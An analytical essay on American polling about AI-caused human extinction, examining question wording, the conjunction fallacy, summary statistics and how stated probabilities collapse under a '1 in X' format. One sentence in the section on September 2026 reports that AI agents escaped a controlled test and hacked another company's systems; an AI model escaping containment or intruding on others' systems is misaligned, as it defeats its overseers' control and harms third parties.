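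Naming a particular cause may do more to raise concern. Early in the second poll, before mentioning any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. Anyone concerned about that should also be concerned about the human race ending, so the general figure should have been at least as high. At least 23% of the sample must have reported concern about extinction by nuclear weapons after not reporting concern about extinction in general.

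YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. A specific cause is easier to imagine than the abstract "end of the human race". Some people may also have become more worried as they went through the survey. Either way, because an AI-only question names a cause, it may produce a higher figure than people's general view of humanity's prospects would support. The same is true of every threat on a list, so this affects the level of concern more than the ranking of threats.

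### Likely by when?

None of the questions in the four polls, as published, sets a deadline. In the Yahoo poll, YouGov asked about "some point in the future", which could mean next year or thousands of years from now.

Answers can depend heavily on the deadline in the question. In the second April 2023 poll, the same people were asked about human extinction from any cause over different periods. Of these, 18% thought it was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51% thought so for the next thousand.

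The 44% in that poll who called extinction from AI likely weren't given a deadline either. If everyone answered consistently, no more than 18% could have thought AI likely to end humanity within ten years, because anyone who thought so should also have expected humanity to end within ten years. Some people probably would have broken this rule because of the conjunction fallacy. But "likely" with no deadline is clearly a much weaker claim than "likely in the next decade", and news reports about a poll rarely make the difference clear.

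### Concern since 2023

YouGov has repeatedly asked about AI ending the human race. Concern fell between 2023 and 2024, then rose to about its 2023 level by spring 2026.

| Interviews | People surveyed | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% |
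| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 citizens | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | – | – | 45% |

The figure for late 2024 comes from Nanji, in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and the one for June 2025 from YouGov (2025).

The 10-point fall between 2023 and 2024 is well outside the margin of error, which is about 4 points when comparing the large poll with a later one. The first poll came days after the open letter calling for a pause, and news about AI and extinction was unusually prominent that spring. Concern may have faded as the coverage did, although YouGov didn't ask people why they had changed their minds. The introduction to the first question can't be the main reason for the fall, because the second April poll left it out and gave the same result.

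The rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June is less certain. Weighting reduces the March sample's effective size to about 610 people. With a similar correction for June, the margin of error on the change is about 5.5 points, just under the 6-point rise. The 9-point increase between late 2024 and spring 2026 is more convincing.

Concern about extinction seems to move with people's general opinion of AI. YouGov found that the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June. Trust in AI to give accurate information also fell. Some people may have become more worried about extinction specifically, while others may have become more willing to agree with any negative statement about AI.

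Knowing more about AI doesn't necessarily reassure people. Nanji reports that in late 2024, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of everyone. This fits the higher concern among AI users in April 2023, but people were rating their own knowledge.

Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 citizens about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. This figure doesn't belong in the series on AI alone, because the question also covers nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Logically, concern should have been at least as high as for AI alone, but about a month later 45% were concerned about AI.

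The difference is small enough to be chance. If it's real, it's probably because naming a specific danger again worried people more than describing a broad category. Adding the 41% to the table would show a dip in early 2026 that may never have happened.

### The warnings of September 2026

Shortly before the September 2026 polls, people inside AI companies publicly warned that their technology could end humanity. Landymore reports that a researcher resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the leading American companies to work together to slow AI development. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed the call. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI posing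 an existential threat within a decade at more than 10%.

These warnings reached a large audience. In an Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that finished on 20 September, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, according to Reuters.

Many people also took the warnings seriously. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who said the technology could kill humanity believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were marketing their products. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but people may distrust an executive in general and still believe a statement that could hurt the executive's business.

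The warnings could therefore have raised the September figures. Public First began interviewing within days of them, and Quinnipiac's release opens by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents. However, neither pollster published an earlier result for the same question about humanity's survival, so answers from before and after the warnings can't be compared.

The questions that pollsters did repeat gave mixed results. In the Ipsos poll, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the series began in March. Each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise could be chance. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's March survey, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53%.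 So the warnings don't seem to have made people more pessimistic about AI in everyday life, though they could still have made extinction seem more likely.

YouGov's trend on extinction offers a little more evidence of a late rise. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. Unless moderates became much less worried, the overall figure must have risen above its 2023 level of 46%. It was still 45% at the start of that April, so much of the increase may have come after that. However, liberals could already have been more worried by April if other people had become less worried.

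Even a sudden increase over those months wouldn't show that the warnings caused it. Over the summer, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. Americans who became more worried could have been reacting to that incident, the later warnings or both.

Partisanship may also have affected responses. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Anadolu Agency notes that President Trump had dismissed warnings about existential risk. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The 17% who chose "almost certain" were evenly split between the two groups.

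### Why a high figure doesn't give a rank

Quinnipiac's 73% is higher than the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons in April 2023, when nuclear weapons tied for first place, but the questions were too different to show that AI has overtaken them. The 2023 question was about nuclear weapons ending the human race, while Quinnipiac asked only whether AI could potentially threaten human survival. If Quinnipiac had asked the same question about nuclear weapons, well over 73% might have been concerned.

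Even if the figure for AI rose on an identical question, that wouldn't show how AI ranks against other threats, because concern about them may have risen too. Readers couldn't tell from the 46% in YouGov's first April 2023 poll whether AI was the most feared threat or one of the least feared until the second poll gave figures for the others.

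## What probabilities do people state, and do they survive a change of format?

In June 2023, half of American adults put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or more. In 2022, a group of college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the same outcome. When researchers later asked those graduates to answer in the form "1 in X", their median fell to 1 in 30 million. These answers depend so heavily on the form of the question that no single figure can represent what people believe.

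### One set of answers, three summaries

Rethink Priorities estimated the June 2023 figures from the answers of 2,407 adults. The mean was 26%, the median 15%, and the most common answer about 1%. Using a separate model, it estimated that 13% answered exactly zero.

A small invented example shows how one set of answers can produce all three summaries. Suppose ten people give these percentages:

0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25, 50, 60, 90

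The most common answer, or mode, is 1%. The median is 15%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10% and 20%. The mean is 26%, the total of 260 divided by ten. Seven of the ten people answered below the mean, and the three highest answers account for 20 of its 26 points. If the most pessimistic person had said 40% instead of 90%, the mean would have dropped to 21%, but the median and mode would not have changed.

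The real answers must have been similarly lopsided. The 13% who answered zero added nothing to the mean, and the other 37% in the lower half added at most 0.37 × 15, or 5.6 points. The upper half added the remaining 20.4 points or more, so their answers must have averaged about 41% or more. Many people answered near zero while many others gave AI a very large chance of ending humanity, and the 26% mean describes neither group well.

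A headline about what Americans think "on average" would probably use the mean, 26%, which is the most alarming of the three figures. Rethink Priorities warned that the mean could mislead and recommended showing the whole distribution. Its later report cited the most common answer and the median, but not the mean. The median is the better guide to what a typical person says. The mean would make sense for pooling everybody's answers into one forecast, but a few careless answers of 90% would raise it a lot.

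Even the median looks high compared with the answers people give in words. In April 2023, 46% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said extinction from AI within 50 years was "not at all likely". If opinion hardly changed by June, some people who would choose that phrase would also give a probability of 5% or 10%.

### The 2018 survey

The same lopsided pattern appeared years before ChatGPT, in answers about extinction from any cause. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans, run by a research intern at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Respondents typed a percentage into a sentence about the chance of human extinction within 50, 100 and 500 years, with the three questions in random order.

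| | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| Most common answer | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Share answering 0% | 34% | 20% | 7% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 6% | 13% | 30% |

The mean estimate for 50 years is 8%, while the median is 1%. The 6% of people who answered 50% or more account for at least 3 of the mean's 8 percentage points.

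Only 5% of respondents gave an answer between zero and 1% for the next 50 years, while 19% answered exactly 1%. Many of the zeros were probably rounded, and someone who thought the chance was 1 in 10,000 may have typed either 0 or 1. This rounding makes little difference to the mean, but it means that the lowest answers can't be used to distinguish a remote danger from an extremely remote one.

Changing "go extinct" to "be wiped out" made no significant difference. The answer options may matter more. In 2013 Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and 24% put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 50% or more, compared with 13% in the 2018 survey. Randle and Eckersley labelled their lowest option, 1 in 100, "No chance, almost no chance" and labelled 2 in 10 a "Slight possibility". A respondent who thought extinction slightly possible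 and went by the labels would have given it a 20% chance.

Results can vary enormously even when the wording stays the same. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg asked two samples of more than 200 people on Mechanical Turk the same question about the next 50 years. The median was 1% in one sample and at most 0.0001% in the other.

Two samples with almost the same views can have medians that differ by several orders of magnitude. Greenberg offered eighteen possible answers, six of them below 1%. If nearly half of people choose one of the tiny figures and nearly half choose 1% or more, the median falls between the two groups, where few people answered, and a few extra people on one side can move it a long way. The means don't have this problem, and they ranged only from 11% to 18% across Greenberg's studies.

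### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The clearest test of format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Between June and October 2022, it ran a tournament that asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, to explain their probabilities for threats to humanity (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, some of the same questions.

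When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Those numbers seemed plausible. The 5% falls between the medians for extinction from any cause in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which were 6% among specialists and 1% among superforecasters.

The researchers then asked the same group again in a different format. They first showed respondents ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in X to give a "1 in X" chance of each disaster.

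| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

One extinction estimate fell from 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000, and another fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Estimates of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity also fell sharply.

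In the new format, the median answer put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million, a third of the chance that a given newborn becomes president. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to about 270 expected deaths, compared with 160 million for a 2% chance. A government that took the percentages literally would treat AI as an emergency, but if it took the odds literally, it would give more attention to road safety than to AI.

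The medians fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but each respondent's answer need not have. Suppose 40% of the graduates first answered almost zero and another 10% gave answers up to 5%. If that 10% and a few others then switched to almost zero, the median would fall to almost zero while nearly half the sample kept high estimates. The two formats still imply completely different things about the typical respondent.

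Percentages also vary from one survey to the next. The graduates' median for AI was 2%, and the median in Rethink Priorities' poll was 15%, although both surveys asked about the year 2100 and recruited through Prolific. Rethink Priorities estimated the views of all US adults, not only graduates, and ran its poll after ChatGPT's release. It also asked respondents about the Center for AI Safety's statement. Any of these differences could have raised the figure. The 15% for AI alone is three times the 5% that both the graduates and the 2018 respondents gave for all causes combined.

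The institute also asked the graduates when humanity would become extinct and how many people would be born before then. In a summary for the institute, Williams reports median answers of the year 2500 and 9 billion births. If respondents meant a 50% chance of extinction by 2500, a constant yearly risk would imply a chance of about 11% by 2100, twice the probability they stated as a percentage. Their answer about births implies an even earlier extinction, because at the recent rate of about 130 million a year, the nine-billionth birth would come in the early 2090s.

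A reader of that summary suggested that people heard the word "extinction", imagined how it might happen and guessed a year, without considering the chance of other dates. That seems plausible, but the institute didn't collect the graduates' reasons. The clash also doesn't prove that individuals contradicted themselves, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Even so, the four questions could lead a reader to four very different estimates of how much danger the graduates saw.

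### Does the order survive?

When people answered in percentages, the median for AI was 40% of the median for extinction from any cause (2 ÷ 5). In the "1 in X" format, it was 50% (15 ÷ 30). The similarity of these ratios is weak evidence that people have a stable idea of how threats compare but not of how probable any of them is, though that may be true.

The total includes the risk from AI, so AI couldn't have overtaken it without a contradiction. To test whether a ranking survives a change of format, researchers would have to compare AI with separate threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics, in both formats.

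A ratio of medians also may not match any respondent's view. Suppose three people put the total risk of extinction at 2%, 5% and 20%, and the risk from AI at 2%, 0% and 18%. The medians are 5% and 2%, so AI appears to make up 40% of the risk, but the three people put its share at 100%, 0% and 90%.

Rounding adds to the problem, because the first ratio would have been 20% if the middle answer for AI had been 1% instead of 2%. People who saw the same list of rare events before both questions could also have lowered both answers by a similar factor without thinking about AI in particular. The ratio would then stay about the same for reasons unrelated to how they rank threats.

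The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2% for both nuclear war and AI, whereas Americans put nuclear war far ahead in polls that make them choose between threats. The equal medians don't show that graduates considered the two equally dangerous. When most answers fall within a few whole percentage points of zero, someone who thinks nuclear war is twice as likely as AI to end humanity can easily type the same number for both.

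Over a shorter period, estimates for the two threats did differ. The median probability of extinction by 2030 was 1% for nuclear war and 0.001% for AI, while for extinction by 2050 it was 1% for both. People evidently thought nuclear war could come at any time, while AI would take longer to become dangerous. This order makes sense and fits the polls, so it is better evidence than the ratio that people can compare threats. The 0.001% median also shows that at least some respondents were willing to use tiny percentages.

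### Why the answers fell

Percentages may push answers up. People mostly see them in elections, exam results and weather forecasts, where the numbers are usually well above 1%, so 1% or 2% can feel like the bottom of the scale. The shortage of answers between zero and 1% in 2018 supports this. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that people often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she was optimistic about AI, then put the probability at about 15%.

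Asking people about an improbable event may inflate their estimates. Morris (2023), writing for the institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when they are made to think about it. If so, a survey on extinction creates some of the concern it measures. But this effect can't explain why estimates fell when the format changed, because both formats made respondents think about extinction.

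The opposite explanation is that the rare events pulled answers down. People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, even when it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A respondent who has read about lightning and newborn presidents may conclude that the researchers expect an X in the millions.

The institute found some evidence of this when it surveyed the public again with a new list that left out the rarest events. Several people chose the lowest probability on the list they saw. Someone who does that with both lists has no particular figure in mind and is using the lowest option to mean "extremely unlikely". Karger pointed out that such people could be badly wrong about the probability, or could just be trying to say that the risk is very low.

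The "1 in X" format can also confuse people because a larger X means a smaller probability. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the larger risk. A graduate who made that mistake and wanted to report a high risk would have typed a very large X, and the researchers would have recorded a very small probability. Such mistakes would have to be common to move the median this far, and the coin and lightning examples should have prevented some of them.

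People may not have a belief about the probability, though both explanations assume that they do and that one format captures it more accurately than the other. Of the 395 people surveyed in 2018, 49 volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory found that many participants just gave a number when asked for one. If people invent a figure on the spot, whatever the question supplies will naturally influence it.

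The 2018 respondents' confidence seems to count against this. On a scale from 0 ("I have no idea") to 100 ("I am totally sure"), their median confidence was 80 for the next 50 years and 57 for the next 500, and 100 was the most common answer for every period. The survey's author had expected much more doubt. But a reader offered a good explanation. Someone may feel sure that extinction is very unlikely, type 1% because it feels like the bottom of the scale, and report high confidence without being sure of the 1% figure itself.

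That reader's account is probably the most accurate. People seem to have a rough sense of how likely a threat is and to turn it into a number using whatever scale they are given. This would explain why the medians in the 2018 survey rose, as they should, with the length of the period, and why a new scale could change the medians 600,000-fold. It would also mean that neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is the graduates' real estimate.

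The specialists' estimates may also depend on the question format. Karger said the public's results were a reason for caution, because people who had roughly matched the experts then lowered their estimates so much. An institute employee, commenting on the institute's announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks. As of September 2024, the institute had not tried the second format on either specialists or superforecasters.

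### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The institute changed both the unit of the answer and the examples people saw beforehand. It also asked the same people again, which may have suggested to some that their first answers were too high. A better experiment would randomly assign people to one of four groups and ask each person only once.

| Unit of the answer | Examples shown first | If percentages push answers up | If rare examples pull answers down |
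|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Common events | High | High |
| Percentage | Rare events | High | Low |
| 1 in X | Common events | Low | High |
| 1 in X | Rare events | Low | Low |

The two explanations predict different results only in the middle rows, which the institute's survey didn't cover. A reader of its announcement proposed testing those rows with two more groups. One would see the chances of lightning and of a newborn becoming president as percentages (0.0003% and 0.00001%) and answer in percentages. The other would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100), and answer as "1 in X". If both effects are real, both groups' answers should fall between those in the outer rows.

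Researchers could test whether people have a stable probability in mind by asking them the same question, in the same format, a few weeks later. If many people went from 10% to 1%, or made similarly large changes in either direction, there would be little point in asking which format best captures their belief. Asking all four groups about nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids would also show whether AI keeps its rank when the stated probabilities change.

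Researchers can only tell which format gives more accurate answers by asking about events whose frequency they already know. As a demonstration, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die of a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The example improved the estimate by raising it, to well above the lightning figure. So an example of a rare event doesn't always lower people's answers, though we can't tell from one person's guess what usually happens.

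In the same interview, Karger described a large experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking about improbable events were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. The institute doesn't appear to have published the outcome. Morris had earlier described another method being tested, in which people don't have to invent a number and say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

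Success with stings and lightning would carry over only partly to extinction, because statisticians can't count past human extinctions the way they count deaths from stings. The tournament can't yet provide a true figure to check the public's estimates against either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction. Karger suggested approaching the problem in stages, for example by asking for the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now, when past records are still a guide but technology may have changed the risk.

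## Do people who call extinction likely believe it?

Many people who say AI is likely to cause human extinction seem to mean only that it could. Survey respondents often contradict themselves about extinction, and most worry little about AI from day to day. Hardly any of those who expect AI to end humanity put it among their top political issues. But few appear to be joking, and people can sincerely believe something without acting on it.

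### Extinction from AI and extinction from anything

In the second of YouGov's April 2023 polls, more people were concerned about AI ending the human race (46%) than about the human race ending from any cause (43%). YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, which breaks a simple rule of probability. If *A* is "AI gets out of control" and *B* is "humanity dies out", then

P(*A* and *B*) ≤ P(*B*),

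because every future in which both happen is also one in which *B* happens.

The 3-point gap is only the minimum share of people who answered inconsistently. If 10% of the sample were concerned about extinction but not about AI, perhaps because they feared nuclear war, then only 33% were concerned about both, and the other 13% who were concerned about AI had expressed no concern about extinction in general. The inconsistency is much larger across all nine listed causes. Only 17% were concerned about none of them, so 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of the sample must therefore have been concerned about a particular cause of extinction without saying they were concerned about extinction in general.

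Tversky and Kahneman showed that mentioning a cause can raise people's estimates of an event's probability. In April 1982 they asked 245 Canadian students about events that might happen the following year. Half estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood, although any flood caused by a Californian earthquake would also be a flood in North America.

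Professional forecasters made the same mistake. On average, they gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, and a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to occur. Someone asked about AI ending humanity may picture an AI already out of control and consider whether anyone would survive. Suppose they put the chance of losing control at 10%, and the chance of extinction if that happens at 50%. The chance of both is 5%, but they may give a higher answer because they have the 50% in mind.

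Mentioning a cause tended to raise people's estimates when the cause was plausible but they didn't think of it on their own. AI was such a cause in April 2023, when few people named it without being given a list. Nuclear war comes to mind easily, yet concern about nuclear weapons exceeded concern about extinction in general by 23 points, a much larger gap than for AI, so something else must have contributed.

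People may be averaging the causes of extinction when they should be adding them up. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very commonly judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, as they would if they were averaging. Someone who averages nuclear war with asteroids and aliens will find extinction in general less worrying than nuclear war. The nine concern figures in the YouGov poll average 46%, close to the 43% for extinction in general. However, respondents answered the general question before seeing the list, so the match may be a coincidence.

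The inconsistency doesn't show which figure is wrong. According to *Support Theory* (1994), an account of how people judge probabilities, an event seems more probable when its description spells out the ways it could happen. The 46% may be too high because the question drew attention to AI, or the 43% may be too low because people forgot some of the ways humanity could end.

The answers may also be less inconsistent than they look, because YouGov asked the general question first and because concern isn't the same as probability. A person could feel calm about humanity dying out peacefully in a million years but dread machines killing everyone. The likelihood ratings can't show whether the answers are inconsistent, because they cover different periods. While 51% thought humanity was likely to end within a thousand years, 70% called nuclear weapons a likely cause, but the question about nuclear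 weapons set no time limit.

Tversky and Kahneman call an answer a fallacy only if people would agree, after an explanation, that they had made a real error and should have known better. A pollster could test this by showing respondents their two answers and asking whether they wanted to change either. The 46% would look inflated if most lowered their concern about AI, while the 43% would look too low if most raised their concern about extinction.

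Even a fallacy wouldn't mean people were insincere. The forecasters presumably meant their estimates, and people make similar errors when thinking about how to spend money. *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (Johnson, Hershey and colleagues, 1993) found that people would pay more to insure a flight against terrorism than against every cause of a crash, including terrorism.

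### How likely is an asteroid to end humanity?

Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so the public's answers about this threat can be checked against those estimates. The intervals below come from *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022), a paper on the danger from asteroids and comets, and *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022), on the future study of the solar system. If impacts occur at random, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − e^(−100/*T*), where *T* is the average interval in years.

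| Diameter | Average interval | Chance in a century | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 50 to 100 years | 63% to 86% | Local |
| 50 metres | 650 years | 14% | Millions of casualties if it hit a major city |
| 140 metres | Tens of thousands of years | 1 in several hundred | Regional |
| 1 kilometre | 1 million years | 1 in 10,000 | Global |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years or more | 1 in 1 million or less | Extinction of many species |

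ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a judgement that humanity could survive the impact of a 10-kilometre asteroid, though the risk of extinction would be high. Smaller asteroids are less likely to cause extinction. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of those wider than a kilometre, so the chance of one hitting Earth this century is lower than the table implies. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives an estimate of 1 in 120,000. The chance of extinction from an asteroid this century must be lower still, and may be around 1 in a million.

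In April 2023, between 44% and 62% of Americans called an asteroid impact at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. They could be right if the question is taken literally, because it had no deadline. But if a 10-kilometre asteroid hits once every 100 million years, the chance of an impact in the next million years is only about 1%, and it takes about 69 million years to reach 50%. Some respondents may have been thinking that far ahead, but it's hard to believe that nearly half were.

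Others may have had smaller asteroids in mind. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, 2025) calculated that an asteroid at least 140 metres across is more likely to hit the Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. Such an impact could devastate a region without threatening the human species. News reports about near misses usually concern asteroids far too small to cause extinction, but they may still make an impact seem likely.

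The polls that limit how many causes people can choose are weaker evidence of exaggeration. In September 2025, 25% of Americans chose asteroids as one of up to three likely causes of extinction. Someone who thinks every cause is extremely unlikely could still sensibly choose asteroids, because a large enough one could kill everyone. By contrast, ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic would do so.

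Ratings and percentages are more likely to exaggerate people's beliefs. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, which is 10,000 times a chance of 1 in a million, so anyone who types 1% for asteroids to mean "very unlikely" overstates the danger enormously. The same could happen with AI, as researchers showed when they switched to "1 in X" and people's estimates collapsed.

People also misjudge more familiar dangers. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, even when told to avoid these errors. If people judge extinction the same way, they will overstate every remote threat, which would explain why so many call asteroids likely.

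But this doesn't show that they overstate the danger from AI. That bias would make people overestimate the danger only if it were small, and could make them underestimate it if it were large. Nobody has a record of past AI disasters from which to calculate the danger, and specialists don't agree on a figure. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something equally bad.

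### Daily worry and political priorities

In the spring of 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and less than 10% worried a lot. The question covered every kind of harm, so even fewer would have worried a lot about extinction in particular. Rethink Priorities points out that readers may wrongly take a headline about people being "very concerned" to mean that those people feel strongly about the subject.

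Low daily worry about AI doesn't prove that people gave false answers about extinction. In the same poll, 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. 28% worried about AI a fair amount or more, so the worried group was large enough to include everyone who thought extinction was at least moderately likely. People who expected extinction tended to worry more, but worry was more closely linked to expecting AI to do more harm than good overall.

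Rethink Priorities suggests that losing a job is easier to imagine than extinction, and that people may dwell on job loss because they feel they can do something about it. It also notes that it didn't measure worry about other issues. People who choose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction may go weeks without thinking about it.

Jain's report on the 2026 poll for *The Argument* gives the clearest sign that stated beliefs about extinction have little effect on voters' priorities. In the poll, 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

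Those figures imply that about 2% of voters did both. So about 7% of those who called extinction likely put AI among their top issues (2 of 27), compared with 5% to 6% of everyone else (4 of 73). Given rounding, the two rates could be identical. Believing that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters considered it a priority.

Insincerity is only one possible explanation for this. Voters could name only two issues, and most face problems that affect them sooner. Jain argues that AI's dangers stay theoretical until people see the effects in their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, which are already among the most exposed to AI. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls didn't show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme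 Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.

The time frame probably matters too, since a voter who expects extinction in several centuries has good reason to care more about rent. People seem to take this into account, as Rethink Priorities' figure fell from 22% to 9% when the period was 10 years instead of 50. Perhaps few of Jain's 27% expect extinction soon.

Helplessness could have the same effect. Someone who thinks no government can stop AI from destroying humanity has little reason to vote on the issue. Jain doesn't report whether voters felt this way.

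People may also give extinction limited priority whatever its cause. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants thought society should devote far more resources to preventing extinction but didn't rank it above all other issues.

To separate these explanations, a pollster could follow up with people who call extinction likely, asking when they expect it and whether anyone could prevent it. If people who answered "within 20 years" and "yes" still left AI out of their top issues, it would be much harder to believe they meant what they said.

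### Careless and expressive answers

Some participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys answer carelessly. The share of people who choose absurd answers can give a rough idea of how common this is in other polls. In YouGov's September 2025 poll about the Rapture, 2% chose a zombie apocalypse as a likely cause of extinction, and 2% chose an alien invasion. When asked whether any living person knows when the world will end, 1% said yes.

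That question had three possible answers, so about a third of people answering at random would have said yes. If 1% of the sample said yes, at most about 3% answered at random, or 4% to 5% allowing for rounding. Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll suggests a similar figure. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,523 people and kept the 2,444 who agreed to take part, answered the questions and passed attention checks, so at most 3% failed those checks.

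Random answers on this scale would barely affect the main results. If 5% of the people in YouGov's second April 2023 poll had answered at random, and half of them had said they were concerned about AI, the share concerned would still round to 46% without them. Random answers would change the average of people's stated probabilities more, since random numbers from 0 to 100 average 50. If 5% of Rethink Priorities' June 2023 sample had typed such numbers, removing them would have lowered the average stated chance of extinction from AI from 26% to about 25%.

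These calculations miss people who always choose the first answer or agree with whatever the question says. They also apply to particular samples, and other opt-in panels may contain more careless respondents.

A bigger problem is that people can call a threat "somewhat likely" without strongly believing in it. In April 2023, 25% of Americans said an alien invasion was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 2% chose alien invasion when YouGov limited respondents to three causes in 2025. Most of the 25% probably answered seriously, and they may have reasoned that anything could happen eventually.

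In the same April 2023 poll, 44% of respondents called extinction from AI likely, and 25% said the same about aliens. Many of the 44% may have given their answer no more thought than the 25% did. But at least 19% of respondents (44 minus 25) called AI likely and not aliens, so they didn't call every threat likely.

Some answers may also express loyalty to a political side. A comment on Rethink Priorities' report suggests that people may choose the threat that a good person on their side is supposed to worry about. This could explain part of the huge party gap on climate change. It is less convincing for answers about AI in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity. It could explain more of the answers about AI now that liberals have become much more concerned than conservatives.

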